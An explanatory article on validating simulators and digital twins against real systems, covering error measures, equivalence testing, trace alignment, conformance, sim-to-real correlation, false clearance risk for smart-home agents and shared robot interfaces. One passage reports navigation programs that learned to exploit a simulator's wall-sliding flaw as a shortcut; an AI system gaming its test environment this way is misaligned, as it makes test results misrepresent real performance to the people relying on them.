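Components that work correctly on their own can also behave differently when combined. In *A Lightweight, Open-Source Network Digital Twin Blueprint for IoT-Edge Environments*, do Amaral and Sofia (2026) report building a digital twin of a small Wi-Fi network. A digital twin is a virtual copy of a particular physical system, which engineers calibrate and compare with measurements from that system. To simulate a congested network, do Amaral and Sofia set the twin to drop 3 per cent of data packets and to cap the data rate. The twin lost 5.9 per cent, probably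 because the cap made a queue overflow. Testing the packet-dropping component alone would have missed the extra loss.

### Errors and distributions

If the model and the physical system receive the same inputs, engineers can compare their outputs moment by moment. The usual measure is the root-mean-square error, which they get by squaring the differences, averaging the squares and taking the square root. This can hide a large error at a single moment. Four differences of 1 metre give a value of 1 metre, and so do differences of 0, 0, 0 and 2 metres. The largest error may matter more when the output is the distance between two drones.

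Recorded inputs help make comparisons between a simulation and the physical system fair. *Subtrace-Conditional Validation of Simulation Models and Digital Twins* (2026) proposes a statistical method that tests a digital twin using past inputs to the real system. The method is meant for systems whose outputs depend on the time and their starting state, where pooling all the outputs would mix unlike cases.

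When chance plays a large part, as in a Wi-Fi network, even a perfect model won't match the real system moment by moment, so engineers compare distributions, meaning how often each value occurs. Do Amaral and Sofia measured a real network of five Raspberry Pi computers for a week in May 2026, and its twin over two days in June.

| Measure | Real network | Twin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median round-trip time | 22.3 ms | 22.7 ms | +1.8% |
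| 95th percentile of round-trip time | 232.6 ms | 26.8 ms | −88% |
| Mean packet loss | 8.49% | 8.50% | +0.1% |
| Median speed of TCP transfers (the type used for most files and web pages) | 7.38 Mbit/s | 3.77 Mbit/s | −49% |

The twin matched the median of the real round-trip delays but not their spread. One in twenty real round trips took longer than 232.6 milliseconds, while nearly all of the twin's took between 20.8 and 26.8 milliseconds. In addition, 48 per cent of the real round trips were quicker than the quickest one in the twin. In the study's scenario, a factory operator wants to know whether a new camera stream would delay urgent control messages. Long delays matter most for that purpose, so this twin would have been misleading despite its accurate median.

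Even the good matches need to be interpreted with caution. Part of the agreement in delay may be luck, because the real network's median delay varied from 10.6 to 47.7 milliseconds from day to day and the two sets of measurements came from different weeks. The match in packet loss depends on leaving out five twin sessions that recorded 100 per cent loss in one test while other tests in the same session worked. With those sessions included, the twin's mean loss would be 15.0 per cent. Although their own case study did neither, do Amaral and Sofia therefore recommend running both systems at the same time and deciding beforehand which runs to exclude.

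Distributions also don't capture the order of events. A radio link that drops every tenth message and one that goes silent for six seconds in every minute both lose 10 per cent of messages. The first might hardly affect a drone flock, but with the second, the drones would be steering by old positions for six seconds at a time.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show agreement

Engineers often test whether the averages of the model and the real system differ significantly. The test assumes that they are equal unless the data are strong enough to reject this. When measurements are few or noisy, the data are seldom strong enough, so a poor model can pass.

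An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the error is too large, and the model passes only if the data rule this out. Engineers calculate a confidence interval for the difference, which is the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, and check whether all of it lies within the tolerance. The invented results below are for a model of a drone's reaction time, with a tolerance of 5 milliseconds either way.

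| Runs of each | Measured difference | 95% confidence interval | Test for a difference | Test for equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 ms | −9 to 15 ms | Not significant | Not shown |
| 500 | 2 ms | 1 to 3 ms | Significant | Shown |
| 500 | 8 ms | 7 to 9 ms | Significant | Not shown; the error is too large |

With five runs, the true error could be 15 milliseconds, three times the tolerance, and the ordinary test would still report no significant difference. With 500 runs, the same test rejects a model that is accurate enough for its purpose. (The standard equivalence test uses a 90 per cent interval, which limits to 5 per cent the chance of passing a model whose true error is at or beyond the tolerance.)

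An equivalence test requires a set tolerance and independent runs. A thousand readings from one flight of ten drones count as only one independent run, because each reading depends on the one before and each drone reacts to the others. Validating a simulated group therefore takes many flights, even if each one produces a lot of data.

### Aligning traces

Comparing two traces (series of recorded states) at equal times can exaggerate the difference between them if one starts late. Muñoz, Wimmer and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *Measuring the Fidelity of a Physical and a Digital Twin* when they compared a lift at the University of Mondragon with a commercial lift simulator. The real lift had been started by hand, so its accelerations were out of step with the simulated ones.

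They solved it with a method that biologists use to compare DNA sequences:

1. Record the acceleration in both systems at the same rate, here about 11 times a second.
2. Decide how far apart two readings can be and still match. The team suggests two to three times the accuracy of the sensor, which gave 0.15 m/s² for a sensor accurate to 0.05.
3. Score each possible pair of readings as 1 − difference/0.15, or 0 if the difference is too large. Readings of 0.70 and 0.76 m/s² score 0.6.
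4. Find the pairing with the highest total score. Pairs have to stay in order, and the algorithm can skip readings in either trace at a cost.
5. Report the percentage of readings that match, and the average and largest differences between matched readings.

At first the algorithm paired the wrong parts. The lift spends about 90 per cent of a trip at a steady speed or standing still, when its acceleration is close to zero, and these near-zero readings match almost anywhere. In one run, matching them scored higher than matching two of the four bursts of acceleration, so the algorithm left those two bursts unpaired. The team fixed this by greatly reducing the weight of readings near zero.

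For a trip from the fourth floor to the ground and back, 94 per cent of the readings matched, with an average difference of 0.05 m/s² and a maximum of 0.12 m/s². The team considers these differences uninformative if fewer than about 90 per cent of the readings match. A cruder model of the same lift matched 83 per cent and failed, while random noise matched 22 per cent, so the method can distinguish a good model from a bad one.

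A simulator can score highly and still have a relevant fault. The real lift makes a small extra movement at the end of each stop to soften it, and the simulator leaves this out. The university cared about passengers' comfort, so the few readings this affects may matter more than most of the 94 per cent.

Alignment also doesn't penalise delay, which is reasonable for a lift that someone started by hand but would be wrong for the outdoor drone flock, where late reactions could make the whole group oscillate. The skipped readings do show how far the traces are out of step. In one comparison of the lifts, the average gap was eight readings, or nearly a second.

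### Conformance in time and value

Systems that combine software with physical parts, such as cars and robots, can differ from their models in both timing and value. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues, 2014) defines two traces as close if every point in one has a match in the other that is less than τ away in time and less than ε away in value. If the software switches between modes, such as driving and braking, the matched points must also come after the same number of switches.

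In this example, a robot and its model receive the same command to brake. Speeds are in metres per second, and an asterisk means the software is in braking mode.

| Time (seconds) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0* | 0* | 0* | 0* |
| Robot | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.1* | 0.1* | 0* |

The speeds differ by up to 1.1 metres per second at equal times, though the traces are close with τ = 0.6 seconds and ε = 0.15 metres per second. The model's speed of 1.0 metres per second at 1.0 seconds matches the robot's 1.1 at 1.5 seconds, and the robot's 2.0 at 1.0 seconds matches the model's 2.0 at 0.5 seconds. All the other points have matches too. Each point in the model's trace must have a match in the robot's, and each point in the robot's must have a match in the model's, because otherwise the test might miss a brief surge in the robot's speed that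 matches nothing in the model.

Engineers can often prove properties of a model that they could never prove of the machine itself. If the machine conforms to the model, a weaker form of those properties also holds for the machine. *Model Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), a survey by Roehm and colleagues, compares the available definitions of conformance. The version submitted for publication, included in Rausch and Oehlerking's *Report on Conformance Testing in the Development Process* (2018), gives the example of a model whose velocity always exceeds 10 between times 1 and 3. If the real system stays within ε of the model in value and τ in timing, its velocity exceeds 10 − ε between times 1 + τ and 3 − τ. *Formal property verification in a conformance testing framework* gives rules for weakening more complicated properties in the same way.

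Suppose the braking model stands still from 1.5 to 10 seconds and the robot's speed trace continues to conform to the model's. The robot must then move at less than 0.15 metres per second between 2.1 and 9.4 seconds. Conformance in speed doesn't show that the two agree on quantities the engineers didn't compare, such as distance. If speed changes evenly between the readings in the table, the model travels 2.0 metres before it stops and the robot travels 3.1 metres. A planner that relied on the model's stopping distance could hit an obstacle even though the speed traces conform.

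The survey also covers definitions that carry over other properties:

| Definition | Requirement | What carries over from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Trace conformance | For the same input, the model can produce every trace that the real system produces | Properties that hold for all the model's traces, including properties about order and timing |
| Closeness in time and value | Every point has a match within τ and ε | The same properties with shorter time windows and looser limits |
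| Reachset conformance | At each moment, the real output is one that the model could have at that moment | Mainly safety properties, such as never entering a forbidden area |

Reachset conformance does not guarantee that the real system follows a path the model could follow. Suppose two delivery routes, A and B, cross at a junction, and a robot in the model always stays on the route it started on. If the real robot starts on A and turns onto B at the junction, it is still always somewhere that a modelled robot could be at that moment. It will therefore never enter an area that both modelled routes avoid, but it may deliver its parcel to the wrong address. Closeness in time and value allows two events less than 2τ apart in the model to happen in the opposite order in the physical system, though some stricter definitions require the order to stay the same.

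All these results assume that conformance holds for every relevant input and starting state, and nobody can test them all on a physical machine. Abbas and colleagues therefore use an optimisation program to search for the input that makes the behaviour of the model and the system differ most. A single counterexample proves that they do not conform. Finding none increases confidence that they do, but Rausch and Oehlerking stress that this is not a proof. The search covers only the kinds of input that the engineers described to the program, and only for the length of the test. Rausch and Oehlerking also warn against making a model so permissive that it conforms to almost anything, because it would rule out too little to be useful.

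Abbas and colleagues argue for comparing a machine with its model, not just with its requirements, because a complex system does many things that no requirement mentions, and some of them are unwelcome. This is especially true of emergent behaviour, which nobody may have thought to forbid. The comparison can reveal a surprising difference before anyone has written a rule against it. Whether the machine will pass a particular test because its model did is a separate question.

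### Beyond the tested range

Validating a simulation under one range of conditions is weak evidence that it holds under another, because a different mechanism may take over. Li and colleagues added delay to Autoware's commands and measured how far the car strayed from its intended path. The typical distance stayed at about half a metre with 0, 10 or 20 milliseconds of extra delay. At 40 milliseconds it jumped from 0.51 to 19.35 metres, and the car failed to take a corner. The arena is only 4.2 metres across, so these distances are presumably at the scale of the virtual town. Anyone who tested only up to 20 milliseconds would have seen almost no effect and might have expected the same at 40.

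Accuracy can also vary between conditions within a single test programme. In the missile example from Weeks and colleagues, the model's fidelity scores at four combinations of distance and launch angle are 1.00, 0.43, 0.14 and 0.06. Testing only the first combination would make the model look perfect. Weeks and colleagues also criticise the common practice of declaring a model valid once and never checking it again.

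A model based on the right mechanism is more likely to be accurate outside its tested range than a curve that merely fits the data. The earlier stopping formula was within 0.2 metres at speeds of 1 to 3 metres per second. At 6 metres per second it predicts a stopping distance of 4.9 metres, but a robot that takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at a constant 3.3 m/s² would need about 6.7 metres. The two predictions differ by at most 0.1 metres at the three tested speeds, so the original data provide little basis for choosing between them. The physical model is better only if its assumptions still hold at 6 metres per second, where the wheels might skid.

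A simulation that replays recorded data is also limited to the range of conditions tested. According to do Amaral and Sofia, a recording of a network's delays is valid only for the conditions and traffic that produced it. If ten robots share a radio channel and engineers add twenty more, the new robots' messages will cause queueing delays that aren't in the recording. The tested range therefore includes the number of agents, as well as speed, weather and load.

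The range can also shift while a system is in use, when parts wear out or, as Pourramezan notes of power equipment, when manufacturers update the firmware. Some engineers therefore keep comparing the model with the system after deployment. Muñoz, Troya and Vallecillo (2024), in *Towards Measuring Digital Twins Fidelity at Runtime*, align only the most recent readings and repeat the comparison at intervals to catch anomalies. *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (2025) describes a car-parts factory's digital twin, which gets new parameters whenever its error exceeds a set threshold. The readings used for such an update become calibration data, so the engineers need new readings to validate the updated model.

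## Does passing in simulation predict passing in reality?

Engineers may run simulated tests to choose between several controllers, or to find out whether one controller will be safe in a particular situation. A simulator can help them choose even if its scores are too high, as long as it ranks the controllers correctly. To approve a single controller, they need to know how often controllers that pass in simulation fail in reality.

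### Ranking controllers

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, proposed judging a simulator by whether the controller that does better in simulation also does better in reality. They tested several controllers on the same tasks in both settings and calculated the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores, which they called the sim-to-real correlation coefficient. It is 1 if the scores lie on a rising straight line and close to 0 if they have no linear relationship.

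The team scanned a room of 6.5 by 10 metres and built a virtual copy of it. Nine navigation programs then each attempted 15 routes three times, both in the copy and in the real room on a small wheeled robot. The 405 real runs took about 40 hours.

With the simulator settings of a 2019 public competition, the coefficient for success rate was only 0.18. Nearly all the programs succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. For a score that also penalises detours, the coefficient was 0.603, and 9 of the 36 pairs of programs changed order between simulation and reality. One cause was that the simulated robot slid along a wall after hitting it, whereas the real robot stops when it hits something. The programs had learned to use the sliding as a shortcut.

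Kadian and colleagues then tried 22 settings, combining sliding on or off with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best setting, with no sliding and no random error, raised the coefficients to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the detour score, and reduced the reversals to five. Real robots move imprecisely, so the most predictive setting was not the most realistic in every respect. The improvement is a calibration result, because the team chose the setting and measured the improvement on the same nine programs. Even with this setting, the program that came second in simulation came fourth on the robot.

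A less detailed simulator can also be better for training. *Rethinking Sim2Real* (Truong, Rudolph and colleagues, 2022) compared navigation controllers for four-legged robots trained in detailed and simple simulators. The detailed simulators calculated the forces on the robot's legs 240 times a second, while the simple one moved the robot directly, once a second, to wherever its last command would have taken it. On a real Spot robot in an office lobby, controllers from the simple simulator reached the goal in all 15 trials, while those from two detailed simulators did so in 6 and 10 of 15.

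Truong and colleagues give two reasons. The simple simulation ran faster, so its controllers gained about ten times as much experience, and the other controllers had adapted to errors in the simulated physics. The result depends on Spot's built-in software, which moved the legs, and the team expects detailed physics to remain necessary for learning to walk or to handle objects dexterously. The study was mainly about training, but its simulated test also ranked the two kinds of physics-trained controller in the wrong order. In a virtual copy of the lobby, one kind succeeded in 60 per cent of trials and the other in 20 per cent. On the real robot, the first succeeded in 40 per cent and the second in 67 per cent.

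Later studies show how much the coefficient depends on matching the test to real conditions. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) reports a correlation of −0.475 between a general benchmark and real robots, but 0.895 for simulations that copied the real set-up. For robot arms picking up objects, *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated results and those of 752 real tests. Its correlations for opening and closing things were also positive, but less certain because there were fewer real trials.

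*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators using five robot controllers that act on camera images and written instructions. The average rank correlations between simulated and real results, which depend only on the order of the controllers, were 0.400, 0.575 and 0.700. The simulator with the middle average matched the real ranking exactly when testers reworded the instructions, but its ranking had no correlation with the real one when they changed the lighting or the image quality. With five controllers, swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking lowers the coefficient from 1 to 0.9, and each controller had only five real trials per task and type of change. Small differences in these averages are therefore weak evidence that one simulator predicts real performance better than another.

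Ranking two systems in the wrong order also matters more when their real scores are far apart. *PolaRiS* (2025), which ranks robot-arm controllers in simulated copies of real scenes, therefore reports both correlation and a measure that gives such mistakes more weight.

### Why a high correlation does not vouch for one pass

Suppose three controllers each drive across the same ten junctions, once in simulation and once in reality.

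| Controller | Junctions failed in simulation | Junctions failed in reality | Score in both | Simulated passes that failed in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 9 of 10 | 1 of 9 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 7 |
| C | 1 to 5 | 6 to 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 5 |

Each controller's total score is the same in simulation and in reality, so the correlation is 1. The correlation uses only these totals, which don't show which junctions each controller passed. Every real failure happened at a junction that the same controller had passed in simulation. Of the 21 passes in simulation, 9 became failures in reality, including all of controller C's.

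The correlation would also stay at 1 if every real score were 30 points lower. This kind of error occurs in practice, though usually on a smaller scale. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong correlations on four tasks for a simulator trained on recorded data, but the simulated scores were slightly higher than the real ones.

*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger error. It tested three robot-arm controllers on household tasks and recorded both success and breaches of safety rules. Across 12 combinations of controller, task and conditions, the correlation between simulation and reality was 0.91 for success but only 0.09 for breaches. In a cluttered scene where testers had moved the objects or changed the target's appearance, the controllers broke the rules in none of 90 simulated trials but in 53 of 90 real ones.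 The same controller still completed this task safely most often in both simulation and reality. The comparison itself may account for some of the gap, because the real scenes only roughly matched the simulated ones, and a person scored the real trials while software scored the simulated ones.

A few real trials can correct a pass rate measured in simulation. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) runs a small number of tests in both settings and uses the differences in results to adjust the pass rate from many simulated tests. For example, if a controller passes 90 per cent of 1,000 simulated tests, and on 20 paired tests it passes 18 in simulation and 15 in reality, the corrected estimate is 75 per cent. The method also gives a confidence interval, and it reduced the real testing needed for a similar level of certainty by 20 to 25 per cent. But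 it doesn't identify which simulated passes would be failures in reality.

### Taking simulated cases to a test track

To check individual verdicts, engineers have to repeat the same cases in reality. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, did this with a self-driving car that turned right at a junction while a pedestrian hesitated in the road. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far it walked before stopping and how long it waited. A run was unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. (The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre.)

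About 2 per cent of 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. The team ran seven cases on a test track in California, where a motorised platform pulled a dummy across the road.

| Cases chosen from the simulation | Track runs | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 that failed | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 that passed but had settings close to failing cases | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 that passed and had settings far from failing cases | 5 | 5 | 0 |

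The simulation was good at finding dangerous cases. Most of the runs it predicted would be unsafe were unsafe on the track, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Choosing cases at random would have wasted most of the track time, and setup alone took eight people half a day.

Passes were less conclusive. Only one case passed in simulation and then failed on the track. The simulated car stayed at least 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, but in one track run the distance fell to 1.94 metres. Two other track runs were safe, at 6.36 and 5.73 metres. The risk was visible in nearby cases, where slightly different timing had led to a failure, but not in the simulated distance, which was larger than in one of the cases that Fremont and colleagues considered robustly safe.

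One failure in 15 runs is a rate of about 7 per cent. Even if the runs were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be 0.2 to 32 per cent. The rate also applies only to the five cases the team picked, not to all the simulated passes.

On the track, a person started the dummy by hand, the driving software ran on different computers, and the laser scanner produced more detailed data than in the simulation. When Fremont and colleagues fed the timings recorded on the track back into the simulator, the car's path still differed from the real one by about 5 to 11 metres or seconds at the worst point. They judged this gap too large for conformance between the simulation and the track to guarantee anything about the real car. In the run that failed, the driving software had switched back and forth between giving way and going first, and a small difference in timing can change which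 it ends up doing.

### False clearance in a smart home

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, set out to measure how often individual passes survive in the real system. They studied software agents that control a home's devices, and define two probabilities for a stated property, such as "the light is off":

- verdict fidelity = P(the simulated and real verdicts are the same)
- false clearance risk = P(the real verdict is a fail, given that the simulated verdict is a pass)

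In the track study, the verdicts matched in 19 of 23 runs, a verdict fidelity of 83 per cent, and the false clearance risk was 1 in 15. Someone deciding whether to deploy an agent that has passed needs to know the false clearance risk, which can be high even when verdict fidelity is high. If a simulator correctly fails 90 cases and passes 10, of which 5 then fail in reality, its verdict fidelity is 95 per cent but its false clearance risk is 50 per cent.

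The real home ran on Home Assistant, a widely used program that connects smart devices. Its record of a light's state can be wrong, so Zhan and colleagues used a camera to check the light independently. Before relying on the camera, they confirmed that switching the light on or off changed the brightness of its images by at least 10 units and at least 20 times the usual variation between images. They discarded two early sessions that failed their checks, one at dusk and one at midday.

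If the camera fails this check or part of the record is missing, the verdict is "abstain". The team excludes abstentions from both probabilities but reports how many there were, because testers could otherwise make a simulator look reliable by dropping the trials that were hard to observe.

The main measurements came from 240 trials in which a fixed program switched lights on or off. All 240 passed in the simulator, SimuHome, on each of four properties.

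| Property | What the test asks | False clearances | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Has the change taken effect when the command returns? | 240 of 240 | 100% |
| Reported state | Does the home's software show the new state after a set delay? | 20 of 240 | 8.3% |
| Observable effect | Does the camera show the new state after that delay? | 42 of 240 | 17.5% |
| Settled effect | Is the light in the right state once everything has settled? | 0 of 240 | 0% |

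The four results differ because a real light takes time to change, and each test looks at a different moment or uses a different source of information. When an agent switches a light off, events happen in this order:

1. The command returns before the software has updated its record, so the completion test fails every time.
2. The software's record changes to "off". A check after the shortest delay, about 50 milliseconds, sometimes still finds the old state.
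3. The lamp dims. The camera could still see light up to a quarter of a second after some commands, even when the record already showed "off". All 42 failures of the observable effect were of this kind, and none happened when switching a light on.
4. The lamp is off, and the software and the camera agree.

In the simulator, the change had already taken effect at every check. The completion figure therefore shows only that the test checked the lamps too early, not that they were faulty. The settled result is enough for an owner who just wants the light off at night, but the earlier results matter if another device acts as soon as the light is supposed to be off. Zhan and colleagues chose lights as a harmless substitute for devices such as a heater on a smart plug.

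Delays can also be much longer. When someone switched on a television by other means, the home's software kept showing the old state, in two cases for at least about 160 seconds.

The pattern was similar when an agent based on a language model chose the actions. In 32 trials with an agent that plans first and then acts, completion failed in all 32, reported state in 4, observable effect in 12 and settled effect in none. Another agent, which decides one step at a time, took the expected action in only 23 of 32 trials. This was below the 80 per cent the team had required, so its simulated and real results could not be properly compared. If an agent acts differently in the real home, its simulated pass and its real result come from different actions.

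### Predicting which passes will fail

A measured risk is most useful if it also applies to unmeasured situations. Zhan and colleagues sorted their earlier trials into classes by property, type of action and the devices involved. If k of the n passes in a class had failed in reality, they estimated the risk that a pass in that class would fail as (k + ½)/(n + 1), so three failures in nine passes give 35 per cent and none in nine gives 5 per cent. They fixed this risk profile before testing it on a new arrangement, in which a real door sensor switched on a real lamp. The passes in this test came from the home's actual software running with virtual devices, not from SimuHome.

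They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast risk and the outcome (1 for a failure and 0 for a pass), so a lower score is better. In the first three sessions, the camera contradicted 7 of 36 passes. Someone who trusted every pass and forecast a risk of 1 per cent each time would score (7 × 0.99² + 29 × 0.01²)/36, or 0.191.

| Forecast | 3 sessions in natural light | 8 sessions with curtains controlling the light |
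|---|---|---|
| Trust every pass (1% risk) | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| One rate for each arrangement of devices and delay | 0.162 | 0.200 |
| Lookup table of delays for each device and action | 0.164 | 0.034 |
| Risk profile | 0.111 | 0.088 |

The risk profile beat the single rate in all 11 sessions, so the earlier failures contained information about the new arrangement. But the lookup table beat the profile by a wide margin in seven of the eight controlled sessions. In the first three sessions, the profile's lead over the table was too uncertain to show which was better. Zhan and colleagues hypothesise that stored delays work best in stable conditions and that the profile may work better when conditions change.

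The eight controlled sessions are also weaker evidence than they seem. They all took place on one day, and six of them produced the same sequence of 12 results. The significance test (p = 0.0039) assumes that the sessions are independent, which is doubtful when most of them had identical results.

The forecasts cover only one home and one arrangement of a door sensor and a lamp, with 132 trials in total. Zhan and colleagues also ran the basic comparison in an office and a second home, and found no false clearances for completion, reported state or settled effect. The lamp software at those sites updated its record only after the device confirmed the change. The cameras there could not time changes of less than a second, so the verdicts on short delays were abstentions. The 100 per cent completion risk in the first home is therefore not a general rate for smart homes, and the forecasts have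 not been tested at the other two sites.

### When two simulators agree

Adding a second simulator may not remove the need for real trials. Zhan and colleagues compared SimuHome with another smart-home simulator, S5-HES, on 160 of the recorded cases. The two never disagreed when both produced a result, and both passed cases that had failed in the real home.

S5-HES works in steps of 100 milliseconds, so it could not assess the 40 cases with a 50-millisecond delay. Requiring both simulators to pass a case reduced the false clearance risk for the observable effect from 30 in 160 (18.75 per cent) to 21 in 120 (17.5 per cent). This small improvement came entirely from leaving out those 40 cases, since the second simulator detected no failures that the first had missed.

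Passing in two simulators is strong evidence only if the simulators make different mistakes. If each misses one real failure in five and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in 25. But if both model traffic lights as changing instantly, both will miss failures caused by the delay in real lights, and the second test won't help catch them.

Using two simulators can still help reduce false alarms. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) tested self-driving software in two simulators and reported a failure only if both showed one. This predicted failures better than either simulator alone, but the failures were those of a small car's digital twin, not the car itself. Requiring both simulators to agree also makes it harder to report a failure, so the rule does less to prevent false clearances.

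*SimFusion* (2026) presents a method for testing self-driving software in two simulators, one simple and one detailed. It treats a failure that appears only in the detailed simulator as more serious than one that appears only in the simple one. A false alarm from the simple simulator wastes some test time, but a failure it misses may never be found. The method therefore uses the detailed simulator wherever the two seem likely to disagree. It can't find failures that both simulators miss.

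### Simulators that learn from data

Some newer simulators are world models, which learn from recordings to generate video of what would happen after each action. Nobody has written down their physics, so engineers can't check it part by part. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of evidence for validating them.

| Level | What developers have to show |
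|---|---|
| L0 | The video looks realistic |
| L1 | Different actions lead to correspondingly different results |
| L2 | The results are valid within a stated range of conditions and length of run, and the system rejects inputs outside that range |
| L3 | Developers can detect failures at and beyond the edge of the range, and can tell whether the simulator or the controller caused them |
| L4 | Within the range, good results in simulation go with good results in reality |

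Oefinger and colleagues tested two driving models on parts of the first three levels. Vista produced more realistic video than Epona, but carried out the commanded manoeuvre in 33 per cent of tests, compared with Epona's 54 per cent. Epona also stayed within 1.8 metres of the commanded path for longer, 3.2 seconds against 1.6. A tester who chose the more realistic-looking model would therefore have picked the one that followed commands less accurately.

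L4 requires evidence that simulated and real outcomes correlate. If developers calculate the correlation from each controller's total score, a world model could meet the requirement and still pass controllers at the wrong junctions, as in the example with controllers A, B and C. Zhan and colleagues present false clearance risk as a way to put the top level into practice, but have measured it only for conventional simulators.

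## What does an identical run-time interface guarantee, and what does it leave open?

A run-time interface is the set of calls, messages and signals through which a running program senses and acts. If a simulator and a robot have the same interface, engineers can test a control program in simulation and run it on the robot without rewriting it. But the interface fixes only how the program gives commands and receives readings. In the smart-home tests, a command to switch off a light took effect at once in the simulator but after a delay in the real home, and identical calls would not have removed that delay.

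### One cycle through Player

Player is free software that connects control programs to robot hardware. The Player Project, which maintains it, believes it was the most widely used robot control interface in the early 2000s. Player has a standard interface for each class of device, such as lasers or wheeled bases. A driver for each model translates between the device's own format and the standard one. The project's *The Player Robot Device Server* compares this to the way an operating system lets a word processor print on many makes of printer.

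Two simulators can take the robot's place. Stage models robots on a flat map, and Gazebo models them in three dimensions with the physics of solid bodies. A configuration file names the driver, so moving from Stage to a robot should require changing this file but not the control program.

In *How to Use Player/Stage*, Owen (2009) develops a program for a robot that collects rubbish. The table follows one cycle of the program, in which the robot meets an obstacle on its left.

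| Step | In the control program | With Stage | With a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense | Calls Read() and gets a distance of 0.3 metres | Stage calculates the distance to the nearest modelled wall | The sonar times an echo, and its driver converts the time into metres |
| Decide | Finds that 0.3 is less than 0.4, so the robot should stop and turn right | Same code | Same code |
| Act | Calls SetSpeed() with a forward speed of 0 and a turn of 60 degrees per second | Stage turns the modelled robot | The driver converts the speeds into motor commands, and the wheels turn |

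The program then waits one second and starts again. The cycle has the same steps with Gazebo. The Player Project's *Working with Player* explains that Player treats Gazebo exactly like hardware, as a source of data and a destination for commands. Player's ready-made navigation software can therefore use a simulated laser in place of a real one. Engineers can control several robots by running one copy of Player for each, and the control program connects to each copy separately.

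Many robot programmers now use ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, which works on a similar principle. Programs called nodes publish messages on named channels, called topics, that other nodes subscribe to. An obstacle-avoidance node might subscribe to one topic for laser scans and publish speeds on another. The scans can come from either a real laser's driver or Gazebo. The use_sim_time setting makes a node take the time from the simulator's clock instead of the computer's.

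### What the shared code removes

Without a shared interface, developers have to write the agent twice, once for the simulator and once for the real system, and keep the two versions consistent. Each version can contain mistakes that the other lacks. Player's SetSpeed() expects turning speeds in radians per second, so Owen's program first converts its speed from 60 degrees per second. If a developer rewrote the program for the robot and forgot the conversion, the command would specify 60 radians per second, or more than nine full turns per second. With a single program, the same mistake would already make the simulated robot spin too fast.

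Baiardi and colleagues argue that if the agent's code is the same in simulation and deployment, any problem that appears only after deployment must come from the model of the environment. This narrows the search for a fault, provided that "environment" includes everything that determines when the code runs.

The agent's code also has to do everything through the interface. Baiardi and colleagues list four things the interface must cover: time, random numbers, sensing and acting, and messages between agents. If a program takes any of these directly from the computer, the simulator no longer controls that part of the run.

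Owen's program gets its timing and its random seed from the computer. It waits one second between decisions using the computer's sleep function, which counts real seconds. If a user sets the Stage simulator to run ten times faster than real time, that wait lasts ten simulated seconds. At its top speed of 1 metre per second, the simulated robot would travel 10 metres between decisions instead of 1. The program also uses the computer's clock to start its random number generator, so the robot wanders differently in each run, and a developer who sees a collision may be unable to reproduce it.

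### Replacing parts one at a time

A shared interface also lets engineers replace simulated parts with real ones individually. Glinsky and Wainer (2004), in *Modeling and Simulation of Hardware/Software Systems with CD++*, did this with a small automated factory in which two conveyor belts carried products between four workstations. They described each part as a component that receives and sends events through named ports. They then moved the parts from the simulation to a microcontroller in stages:

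1. Everything ran in simulation.
2. The scheduler, which decides where each product goes next, moved to the microcontroller.
3. The controller for the digital display followed.
4. Everything else moved except the conveyor engines, which remained simulated.

The ports stayed the same throughout, so the models needed no changes and the same test files still worked. Each line of a test file gives an input, the expected output and a deadline. In one test, a job for belt A arrived at 9.100 seconds and the belt had to start by 9.300. In the simulation it started at 9.110.

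If a test fails just after a swap, the new part or its connection is the obvious place to look. A team can also swap the parts in any order, so it can begin testing before all its hardware arrives. Glinsky and Wainer report the same results with the scheduler on the microcontroller as in simulation. But the event logs they print come from different runs, so the logs support this claim for the order of events but not the exact timing.

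### What co-simulation standards fix

Parts from different companies often come with their own simulators, each with its own clock. Running these simulators together is called co-simulation, and several standards govern how they exchange data. *Distributed co-simulation for software-in-the-loop testing of networked railway systems* (Pieper and Obermaisser, 2018) proposes a design that combines two of these standards. It would let train manufacturers test their devices together over the internet without giving one another their software.

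One of the two is the Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI). Under this standard, a company packages its model as a single ZIP file, which contains the program and a description of its inputs and outputs. The FMI Standard specifies the calls that other software uses to run the model. A coordinating program, called the master algorithm, repeats three steps:

1. Give each model its inputs.
2. Have each model advance to the next communication point, for example a tenth of a second later.
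3. Collect the outputs and pass them on.

Between communication points, each model runs without input from the others. Suppose two models each simulate one drone and exchange positions every 0.1 seconds. If the drones fly at 5 metres per second, the position each has for the other is off by up to half a metre by the end of a step. The master algorithm also affects the result. Both drones react to old positions if it runs the models in parallel, but only drone A does if it runs A first and passes the result to drone B. In a test of collision avoidance, the two arrangements could produce different near misses.

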